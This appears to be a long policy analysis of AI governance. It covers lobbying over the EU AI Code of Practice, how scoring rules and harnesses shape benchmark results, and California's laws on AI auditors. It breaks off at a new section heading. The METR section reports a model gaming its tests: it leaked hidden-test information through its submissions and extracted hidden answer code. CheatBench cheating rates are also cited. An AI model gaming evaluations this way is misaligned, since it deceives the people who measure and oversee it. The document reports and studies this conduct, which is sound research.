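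The groups also obtained papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to EU governments. Both companies asked, in identical words, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to move to the optional list. The chairs made that change in the next draft.

This is good evidence that the two companies coordinated and got what they wanted, but weaker evidence that they caused the change, because the chairs had already adopted the criterion that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. The papers also went to governments, whose representatives met the chairs separately. If lobbying did change the list, it may have worked through those governments rather than the workshops that the complaint is mainly about.

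The Commission rejected the accusation. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own description of the process, in which developers had their own workshops as well as the general meetings. The Commission would have been more convincing if it had admitted the extra access and defended it.

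Google had complained in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Google and the campaigners could both be right, because developers were a small minority in the large meetings but had the chairs' full attention in the smaller ones.

A second accusation concerned the end of the process, when the chairs were finishing the text in private. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) alleged in an opinion article, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access. The mandatory list was the same in July as in March, so any such access did not remove another risk from it.

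The campaign groups also objected to the consultants who supported the AI Office, and prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU bodies (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). One consultancy, Wavestone, had been helping French companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot and won a Microsoft partner award while it was working on the code. Another, Intellera, belongs to Accenture, which sells generative AI services. The corporate members of the third contractor, the think tank CEPS, included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

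These ties matter because the consultants collected questions for meetings and, according to insiders, reviewed or summarised written comments. A chair with hundreds of submissions to read may depend heavily on a summary, but the campaigners do not show that anyone slanted the summaries. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom they consulted, said that such ties don't automatically amount to a conflict of interest, though they may be a political problem.

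The Ombudsman does not appear to have published a decision on the consultants. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* mentions an inquiry into possible gaps between the act and a related code, including on energy reporting, but that inquiry seems to be separate.

### Who signed, and what the code means for the others

The Commission had published a full list of signatories by August 11, 2025, according to *European Commission publishes full list of AI companies signed up* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. Elon Musk's xAI accepted the risk list by signing the chapter on safety and security, but it did not sign the chapters on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty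 and went beyond the act.

Meta's top lobbyist had threatened that the company would not sign the code unless it changed significantly. The chairs then moved discrimination and softened the copyright rules, but Meta still refused to sign. The risk list may not have been the main obstacle for companies. A source at a nonprofit told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry's resistance to outside evaluation and risk reduction was "nothing compared to" its resistance on copyright.

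Companies that don't sign the code have the same duties under the act. The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains that they must prove compliance by other means, which may be more burdensome. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests that these companies compare their own measures with the code's, and warns that they may get more requests for information. Meta could therefore leave manipulation out of its assessments, but it would probably have to explain why. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models.

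Signing the code does not protect a company from enforcement. According to the second draft, following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, and developers remain responsible for systemic risks it doesn't cover. The AI Office could in principle take action against a signatory that carefully assessed all four listed risks but ignored another systemic risk.

Nobody outside the Commission can yet tell how much the list matters in enforcement. The Commission questioned companies after its powers began in August 2026, but it has not said which of them had signed the code, or whether it asked those that had not about the same four risks. It also does not appear to have announced a penalty based on the code.

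The AI Office reviews the code regularly and can encourage updates, so officials largely control when the list is reopened. One reason to reopen it is that the chairs wrote the second draft assuming it would cover only a few models and developers. They said that if this proved wrong, they might need a more detailed system that concentrated on the most dangerous models. The assumption already looked doubtful when the final code appeared, because so many models had passed the threshold.

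### Shared judgment or industry influence

The four mandatory risks closely resemble the categories in developers' own safety frameworks. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks already covered weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. The code includes the automation of AI research under loss of control.

Shared expert judgment could explain most of this. President Biden's order, issued a year before the chairs' first draft, asked companies for test results on dangers that closely match the code's four risks. Weapons and cyberattacks also meet the chairs' criteria under almost any interpretation.

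However, agreement between these lists doesn't prove that the groups behind them reached the same view independently. People with ties to AI developers contributed to Biden's order, and researchers such as Anderljung and Bommasani worked on influential documents on both sides of the Atlantic. Companies could have shaped the experts' ideas years before anyone lobbied the chairs.

The inclusion of manipulation is the best evidence that developers didn't dictate the list. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion while the chairs were writing the final text, but the chairs kept manipulation on the mandatory list. OpenAI later listed it again in the framework it wrote partly to comply with the code, so the chairs, who were outside experts, seem to have led the company to restore a risk it had dropped. But Corporate Europe Observatory does not report any company asking the chairs to remove manipulation,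 so they may not have faced much pressure to drop it.

The case for industry influence is strongest on discrimination, where two companies made a specific request and the drafters granted it. Dated working drafts from December 2024 to March 2025 would help show why the drafters did so. If the chairs had decided to move discrimination before the companies' papers arrived, or if researchers without company ties had made the same legal argument, lobbying would look much less important. If the chairs had defended its place on the list until governments passed on the companies' request, lobbying would be the more likely cause. The minutes of the developers' workshops and the written submissions would also help, and the AI Office could publish them with any trade secrets removed.

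## How testers' rules change a model's score

The EU's code of practice specifies which dangers companies should assess, but someone still has to run the tests and decide how to score them. Nonprofits that don't sell models do some of this work. Their scoring rules are also evaluation categories, and changing those rules can affect a score more than using a better model.

### Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

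On September 3, 2026, the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for the model on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%. The test is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the goal and then reach it.

The scoring already involves some choices. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with a human baseline:

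level score = (human actions ÷ model's actions)².

ARC Prize divides the human's number of actions on a level by the model's and squares the result to penalise wasteful play. A model that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for that level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. A model can therefore score low either because it takes many more actions than the human or because it can't finish the levels.

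The gap between Astra's two scores comes from the harness, the software that passes a model each screen, sends back its moves, and controls which tools it can use and what it can remember. In March, ARC Prize said it would give every model the same prompt through a bare interface and allow no special harness in its official scores. It had tested harnesses that researchers built with a few of the public games in mind. One from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0% on another. Much of the first result evidently came from the researchers knowing what kind of game to expect.

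A bare interface can also distort a score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official software discarded a model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn.

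OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from one move to the next, and the other, called compaction, summarises old history instead of deleting it. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he still ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowed general settings that any customer can use. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" if companies used different settings, but thought reporting settings and costs clearly would deal with it.

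ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for Astra, 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness adds memory features designed by the model's developer, which for Astra were retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the score to compare with other companies' models because the Standard conditions don't depend on who made the model. The 99.9% shows what Astra can do with the memory OpenAI built for it, which is probably closer to what a customer wants to know.

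Astra's score depended more on the harness than on the amount of reasoning. In the Standard harness, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on its reasoning setting. With OpenAI's memory features, it scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting, including "none", and every run cost less than its Standard equivalent.

Changing the harness also raised the score slightly more than switching between two leading models. Claude Opus 5 held the previous record at 30.2%. Astra scored 32.5 points higher in the Standard harness, and changing Astra's harness added another 37.2 points. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness that Nvidia built.

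OpenAI used the higher figure. The results table in its *GPT-6 Astra* lists Astra's 99.9% in the same row as 30.2% for Opus 5 and 7.8% for Sol. In a footnote, OpenAI says that Astra ran with two changed settings "to better match real-world performance", but not that the other two models ran without them. This omission is especially odd for Sol, because five weeks earlier OpenAI had argued that Sol's 7.8% was misleadingly low. OpenAI couldn't have replaced it with 38.3%, because that score came from the public games rather than the semi-private ones that ARC Prize uses for official scores, but it could have explained the difference.

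The Next Web admits that its own launch coverage compared 99.9% with 7.8% without mentioning the harness. It also notes that OpenAI hid nothing, since any developer can use the same features. That is a good defence of the 99.9% score but a weaker defence of comparing it with 7.8%. The fair comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%, which still shows an eightfold improvement.

### What to do with a model that cheats

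The nonprofit METR had a harder problem with GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon. It gives a model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, and fits a curve relating the length of a task to the model's chance of success:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^k).

Here t is the time the task takes a skilled person, k describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so a horizon of 11 hours means the model succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person 11 hours. The model may finish them much faster.

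Sol cheated more often than any public model METR (2026) had evaluated with the same basic harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. On one task, Sol put code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

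| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest (270 ÷ 11.3 ≈ 23.9). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says that horizons on METR's original chart doubled every four months. At that rate, the marking rule makes as much difference as about 18 months of progress (4.6 doublings). Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February, under METR's usual rule. If cheating counts as success, Sol can do tasks that would take a person nearly seven working weeks.

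Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that best separate strong models, so the interval for the middle estimate runs from 13 hours to more than a year.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and did not reach the Critical level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. METR therefore reached its most important safety conclusion partly from OpenAI's own data, using a category that OpenAI had defined.

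The right rule depends on what the score is used for. An employer should count cheating as failure, because a program that only passes its tests by reading the answers is useless. Someone assessing cyber risk might reasonably count some of the same attempts as successes, because breaking into hidden files is a useful hacking skill.

If a regulator used the time horizon as a capability threshold, METR's usual rule could also let a model that cheated more escape safeguards that applied to an equally capable model that cheated less, because cheating would lower its score. A regulator could avoid this by setting a separate limit on cheating.

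The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, has built a test for this called CheatBench. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports cheating rates from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok. But Mantas Mazeika, who worked on the test, said an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce cheating. METR also thinks its prompts and task wording affect the rate, so a tester may partly determine both how often a model cheats and how much the cheating matters.

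METR's other choices have had smaller effects. When METR changed its set of tasks in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, though the models themselves had not changed. A November re-analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that accounting for people's failed attempts at the tasks would raise horizons by 28 to 47%, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. METR's trend therefore seems more reliable than its figure for any single model, which is inconvenient for regulators because a capability threshold applies to one model at a time.

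### FrontierMath and its funder

ARC Prize and METR chose these rules themselves. The main concern about FrontierMath, a set of very difficult original mathematics problems, was who had paid for it. The research group Epoch AI published it in November 2024 without disclosing that OpenAI had funded it. Epoch added an acknowledgement of the funding to its paper on December 20. That same day, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, when no earlier model had reached 2%.

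In January 2025 a post on the forum LessWrong drew attention to the acknowledgement, and Epoch then gave a fuller account. OpenAI had commissioned the 300 problems at the core of the benchmark, owned them, and had access to most of the solutions. Its agreement with Epoch had prevented disclosure until around the launch of o3. Epoch conceded that it should have negotiated harder for openness, particularly towards the mathematicians who wrote the problems, some of whom hadn't known about OpenAI's role.

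OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. Epoch also prepared a holdout set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. The holdout is the better safeguard because Epoch can use it to check whether a model does suspiciously better on problems whose solutions OpenAI has, while outsiders can't check a verbal promise about training.

In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3, which scored about 10%. This doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because the released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December, and Epoch said that OpenAI might also have used a stronger harness, more computing power or a different selection of problems. Still, Epoch was willing to publish a much lower score than OpenAI, its funder, had.

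In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected version of the benchmark, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Tier 4, the hardest group, went from 50 problems to 43, so each problem is now worth more than two percentage points. Errors can also hold scores down. If the answer key is wrong for a fifth of the problems, a model that solves every problem correctly scores only 80%, and a safety rule that takes effect at 85% won't apply to it. Astra's 97.6% on the corrected set therefore isn't directly comparable with scores on the original.

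Even with a corrected test, someone has to publish the results accurately. The Next Web reports that Fortune compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch post and found five changed figures. The FrontierMath score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78%, then to 83%. Some of the other edits favoured Anthropic, and OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points with the set-up. But OpenAI should have said what had changed, because it was publishing a competitor's score.

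### OpenAI's part in SWE-bench

OpenAI has also influenced a shared test, SWE-bench, by endorsing it and later rejecting it. The test, created by a group led by Princeton researchers, gives a model real bugs to fix in open-source software and then runs tests on each fix. In 2024 OpenAI hired 93 programmers to review 1,699 SWE-bench problems and discarded 68.3% of them, mainly because the instructions were vague or the tests might reject a correct fix. It published 500 of the remaining problems as SWE-bench Verified, which soon became a standard measure of coding ability.

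In February 2026 OpenAI announced that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value. It had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. Those 82 make up 16% of the full set. If a model could never honestly pass them, its highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best models were already near 80%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but later rejected that too. OpenAI's table of coding results for Astra includes neither test.

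The audit was biased, though not necessarily on purpose. Because OpenAI concentrated on problems that models failed, it was likely to find errors that had lowered scores and less likely to find tests that were too easy to pass. But the finding about training data suggests that scores may also have been too high, since familiarity with the problems would have raised them.

OpenAI was probably right to drop SWE-bench Verified, and Epoch came to a similar view of the benchmark in September, when it rated it "Flawed". A developer might drop a test because its models do badly on it, and OpenAI competes with the companies that used this one, but its newer choices of test don't look especially self-serving. In the results it reports for Astra, Claude Fable 5 is very slightly ahead on the main part of FrontierCode, a coding test, and Fable 5.1 leads by 4.5 points on a general index from the firm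 Artificial Analysis. Still, much of the field had relied on one company's opinion both when adopting SWE-bench Verified and when abandoning it.

### Who should write the tests

Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They compare four arrangements:

- a government develops the test itself
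- a government works with a contractor
- an outside group develops it with a grant
- an AI company develops it

They propose nine criteria for choosing who should develop a given test. They apply these in two steps, asking first who is capable and then who is suitable. An AI developer will often pass the first step easily because it has the skills and information, but its conflict of interest is a problem at the second.

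FrontierMath doesn't fit neatly into any of the four arrangements. Epoch, an outside group, developed it with money from a company whose models the benchmark would test. A public grant would have removed that financial tie, but it probably wouldn't have prevented the errors in the problems.

The paper also warns that developing an evaluation and conducting one can be hard to separate, which is a serious difficulty for any plan to assign the two jobs to different groups. ARC Prize wrote the games, but the dispute over Astra was about how much a model could remember while playing them. METR's three estimates for Sol used the same tasks and attempts. If a government paid an independent group to write the tasks but let developers run and mark them, the developers would still make the kinds of choices that separated 62.7% from 99.9% and 11 hours from 270.

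The testers' independence from OpenAI mattered most for what the public could see. OpenAI gave only Astra's higher score in its launch post, while ARC Prize published both scores and explained the rules behind them. METR published all three estimates for Sol. Readers who disagree with ARC Prize's preference for the Standard harness can use the other score, and those who think METR marks cheating too harshly can see how much that rule changes the estimate.

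These testers still have ties to the companies they test. ARC Prize accepts money and computing credits from AI laboratories and discloses these contributions. Its policy gives donors no influence and no special access to the hidden games, and bars staff and board members from decisions about companies in which they have an interest. Three academics review the policy but not every result.

The same policy limits which models get official scores. A company that sells access to its models must have more than $10 million a month in revenue before ARC Prize will test them for its main leaderboard. ARC Prize argues that firms of that size are under commercial pressure to build models that work outside the benchmark. The rule could still exclude an excellent model from a small company, much as the revenue thresholds in frontier AI laws could exclude a small company's dangerous model.

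The policy also caps each official run at $10,000, although every Astra run in ARC Prize's table cost more than $17,000. ARC Prize may apply the cap to what it actually pays, not to list prices, but it doesn't say so. Because the rule is published, outsiders can ask about the discrepancy.

METR's access to non-public information can limit what it publishes. It evaluated Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR says the review was for trade secrets and didn't change its conclusions. But it also says that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight. In November, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential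 RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that the published version omitted some of the findings that had most influenced its conclusions about risk.

Access alone wouldn't be enough, because METR also has limited staff. METR warns on its tracker page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it may measure some models late and skip others. A missing result may therefore reflect METR's workload more than the model.

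Testers would still have to make difficult judgments even if they had better access, more money or a state auditor's licence. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR's latest tasks include more open-ended work, such as designing a new AI evaluation. Newsroom America reports that METR's researchers scored the models' designs themselves and found none of them useful. Such a task has no answer key, so other experts could reasonably score the designs differently, though METR's researchers may well be right.

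## Licensed auditors and who decides what they examine

METR and the ARC Prize Foundation choose their own methods, and no public body checks whether they are qualified to test AI models. In September 2026, California passed two laws that begin to regulate outside auditors by setting rules on who may conduct audits and who may pay for them.

An auditor's independence depends not only on its finances but also on who chooses it, who sets the standard for how safe a model or company must be, and who decides which models, risks and records the audit covers. Different people can hold these powers. For example, a state could pick auditors by lottery but let them check only whether a developer had followed its own policy, or a developer could hire its preferred auditor but have to meet a demanding standard written by a legislature.

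### California's registry and its voluntary credential

California Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on September 9. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a public registry of AI auditors. SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a credential for auditors with proven expertise, known in the law as independent verification organisations. The state's Government Operations Agency will run both schemes.

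Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" must be registered from January 1, 2029. A covered audit examines the internal controls that a company needs in order to comply with state law, so a nonprofit that measures a model's hacking ability for research probably doesn't have to register. Registered auditors must list the standards they apply and explain any claim that their methods are accurate. The agency doesn't have to test auditors' competence before registering them, but it can remove those that break the rules.

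The credential is harder to get. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an applicant must show that it can assess the risks of AI systems and must submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The agency decides whether to accept the applicant and can later suspend it for reasons such as a conflict of interest or poor cybersecurity. SB 813 doesn't list any risks an applicant must cover.

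Neither law requires a developer to undergo an audit. California has twice come close to requiring one, in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, and in SB 53, which lost its audit requirement before he signed it. For now, a developer decides whether to have an audit, hires the auditor and agrees on the scope with it. Under AB 1405, the auditor's report must describe that scope, anything the auditor couldn't assess and any gaps in its access. The auditor gives the report to the developer, and AB 1405 doesn't require either of them to publish it.

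Developers also keep much of the control over the standard they are audited against, because an audit of compliance with SB 53 would measure the largest developers against their own safety frameworks. SB 813 also directs the agency to identify outside standards, with help from working groups that must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Consumer and labour groups are not guaranteed a place in the working groups, though the agency can consult them. Engineers from competing companies may stop one company from getting a standard that suits only itself, but they could still agree on one that is easy for all their companies to meet.

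### What the independence rules cover

SB 813 and AB 1405 both let the audited company pay the auditor. Under SB 813, a credentialed organisation can charge reasonable market rates but can't accept a fee that depends on its findings. AB 1405 bans auditors from evaluating their own work, so a firm that designed a developer's safety controls couldn't audit them.

AB 1405 restricts moves from a company to its auditor more than moves in the other direction. An auditing firm can't assign someone to audit a company if that person worked there in the previous 12 months and had material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Earlier drafts also banned auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. The final law only stops individuals from seeking, negotiating or accepting such a job while they are taking part in the audit, so they can apply as soon as it ends.

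Dropping the longer ban weakened the law, because an auditor who hopes for a job at a company has a reason to be agreeable long before applying. But the change is defensible. Few companies employ people with these skills, and an auditor who worked for several of them could have been barred from most of the field's good jobs for a year at a time.

AB 1405 treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence rules if they follow those of their own profession, and California's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. Those professional rules also require independence and competence. Still, the provision gives large accounting firms an easy way into the market, and they are better prepared to check a company's records than to test whether its model can design a virus.

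### What an audited company gains

In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, SB 813 makes the fact that an audit took place under an identified standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Lawyers writing for Mondaq find the exact meaning unclear but think courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

The provision concerns whether an audit took place, not how well the company did in it. A jury might therefore learn that a developer hired an auditor and then ignored its most serious warning, which would be unlikely to help the developer. The provision also doesn't require the auditor to hold the state's credential.

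CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that under the original bill, the Attorney General would have designated private regulators to certify models. In a lawsuit over injury or property damage, a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. Applicants for designation would have had to explain how they would deal with dangers including cyberattacks, weapons and "malign persuasion".

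A later version gave much of this work to a new state commission. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the commission would have written two sets of standards, a minimum set based on California law and an advanced set based on emerging best practice. Legislators then dropped the commission, and the agency now identifies standards and reviews applicants' proposed methods. Fathom, a nonprofit, sponsored the bill.

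Dropping the presumption along with the commission made sense, because a private organisation whose certificate could defeat a lawsuit would need close supervision. An overly lenient audit does less damage if it only counts as evidence. But that weaker legal benefit also gives developers little reason to buy an audit that the law doesn't require.

### The governor's order and the November report

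Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom brought the deadlines forward. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gives the agency until May 1, 2027 to publish its criteria for the credential, eight months earlier than SB 813 required, and until December 1, 2027 to open the registry, 13 months early. The order doesn't change the date on which unregistered audits become illegal, so auditors will have more than a year to register.

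The order also asked for advice on placing credentialed organisations inside the laboratories of all large frontier developers. It asked whether outsiders should verify developers' safety frameworks and risk assessments under standards that an independent verification organisation had found adequate. The auditor could then have judged the standard as well as the company, so an auditor that depended on developers for its income would have had a say in how strict their obligations were.

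The report that followed in November gives the first of these powers to the state. California would set baseline standards, and licensed organisations would turn them into tests. If the state required that a model not give an untrained person significant help in making a known biological weapon, a licensed organisation would still choose the tasks, recruit the untrained people and decide how much help was significant. Choices like these can change a result a great deal, as Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

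Companies would have to undergo this testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) describes an aim to have auditors assess risk accurately and not produce "regulatory theater". But the report covers only catastrophic risks, as CalMatters points out, so it leaves out discrimination, job losses and harm to children's mental health. The report argues that a system of credentialed auditors would make it easier to test for other harms later.

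The state could revoke the licence of an organisation that lacked independence or technical skill. The report also recommends that California consider having officials assign auditors to companies, so that companies no longer hire their own.

The best evidence for that proposal comes from auditors. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with labs so that the labs will keep working with them. METR had a reason not to admit this, since it makes METR's own work look less reliable. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that Bauer-Kahan has heard the same from evaluators and wonders what they avoid saying to get more access and contracts.

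A ban on fees that depend on results does little about soft pressure, because a company can pay the full fee for a harsh report and then never hire that auditor again. If officials assigned the audits, the company couldn't punish the auditor this way, though it could still be slow to hand over records. But officials could also send an unfriendly auditor to a company the governor disliked. Choosing the auditor by lottery from qualified organisations would avoid most of that problem.

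### Illinois, Anthropic and the White House

Illinois has gone further than California by requiring annual audits from 2028 under SB 315. These audits only check a developer against its own framework, so the auditor may have to interpret what the developer wrote. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, an auditor hired by OpenAI would have had to decide whether the company's misalignment safeguards applied to a model without long-range autonomy.

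Anthropic's draft federal bill would also require outside evaluators. Laboratories could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, which is nearly the same rule as California's. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants a stronger safeguard, in which companies and governments pay evaluators from a common pool. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic supports the idea. Congress could add the pool to the bill without changing the compute threshold or the test for blocking a model.

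In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, from September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed with President Trump to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. If a company and its auditor agree on an easy standard, the government can object but can't use the accord to impose a stricter one.

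| Scheme | Who sets the standard | Who chooses the auditor | Who fixes the scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's 2026 laws | Developers, in their frameworks, alongside standards the state identifies | Developer | Developer and auditor |
| California's November proposals | State | Developer, or possibly state officials | State in outline, auditor in detail |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Developer, in its framework | Developer | Legislature, which limits it to the framework |
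| Anthropic's draft bill | Mostly the developer | Developer | Congress, if it names the risks as the June framework does |
| White House Accord | Company and auditor | Company | Company and auditor |

The company chooses the auditor in every scheme except possibly California's proposed one. Legislators have focused more on how auditors are paid, perhaps because a financial conflict of interest is easier to describe in a statute.

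### Regulatory markets

California's November proposals resemble a theory from *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. They argued that governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI, while companies that regulate themselves don't answer to the public. They proposed that a government set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire one of these regulators, which would compete to find better and cheaper methods.

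With self-driving cars, for instance, the government might set a maximum rate of serious crashes. One private regulator might rely on simulations and another on inspecting the software. The government would compare the results and withdraw the licence of a regulator whose clients had too many crashes.

Hadfield was one of four experts who advised on the November report. That may explain the resemblance, though the idea of separating public goals from private methods is much older than her work with Clark. Clark's role in the theory is weak evidence that California designed its plan to suit Anthropic, because he and Hadfield published the theory before the company existed. Anthropic did welcome the report's attention to independent evaluation, but the option of having officials assign auditors departs from the theory, in which companies choose their regulators.

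The obvious objection to regulatory markets is that companies would choose the most lenient regulator, so competition would reward leniency more than good methods. Siegel-Singh compares AI audits to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted.

Hadfield and Clark's answer is that the government must supervise the regulators and be willing to revoke a licence. Whether that works depends on how often the government catches a lenient regulator. Suppose a strict report is certain to lose the client, while a lenient one keeps the client but costs the regulator its licence, and so all its business, if the government finds out. Then honesty pays only if

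chance of being caught > client's share of the regulator's business.

The government has to catch more than one lenient report in ten if the client provides a tenth of the regulator's income, and more than one in two if the client provides half. Because there are only a few frontier developers, a regulator that specialises in them will probably depend heavily on each one.

Leniency is also harder to detect when the harm is a catastrophe than when it is a car crash. If a careful regulator has four clients, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, it has a 67% chance of a clean record after ten years (0.99^40). A lenient regulator whose four clients each have a 2% chance still has a 45% chance of a clean record (0.98^40). A government that waited for catastrophes would risk terrible harm and learn very little about which regulator to trust, so it would have to examine near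 misses and have a second organisation repeat some of the tests.

Several proposals would help with this. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September asking companies to give several evaluation groups the same access as their own safety staff. A lenient auditor would be easier to spot if a competing auditor had tested the same model. The signatories also want evaluators to have full control over what they publish and to disclose conflicts of interest. Siegel-Singh wants evaluators to share their work so that others can judge its quality. Paying and assigning auditors centrally would deal more directly with their fear of losing a client, and an experiment with pollution auditors in India gives some reason to expect this to work.

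Compulsory audits may also have a drawback. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy & Technology warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they are assessed only to satisfy the law, which makes it harder for assessors to persuade them to make deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan worries more about companies that hold audits for show, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. Both could be right, since a legal duty would improve auditing most at companies that would otherwise have had no audit or a sham one, but might make the most willing companies a little less open.

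### Who could do the work

All these schemes need qualified auditors, and there aren't many. O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues say a proper evaluation can require experts in privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety. They also want auditors to study the incentives inside a company, which requires access to its staff as well as its models.

Auditing can be expensive even for a skilled group. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of computing credits for an OpenAI model, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). OpenAI supplied the credits free, and the model came from the same family as those that took part in the attack. METR thus depended on the company it was investigating for both the credits and the model. That doesn't mean its findings were wrong, and they were embarrassing for OpenAI. But a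 smaller auditor without free credits might have had to read far less of the evidence.

People also move between the organizations that are supposed to check one another, as several contributors to California's earlier reports have done. One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer and gave the company's response to the November report. An auditor may likewise review the work of a former colleague or a possible future employer. California's ban on auditing a recent employer covers only the most direct of these conflicts.

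Demand for auditors could soon grow quickly. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit", and the FRONTIER Act in Congress would require testing nationwide. If only three or four organisations can examine a frontier model properly, a lottery among them won't give a company a very different auditor from the one it would have hired. The state would also hesitate to revoke an auditor's licence, because the others might lack the staff to take over its audits.

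## Evidence from chip exports and other regulated fields

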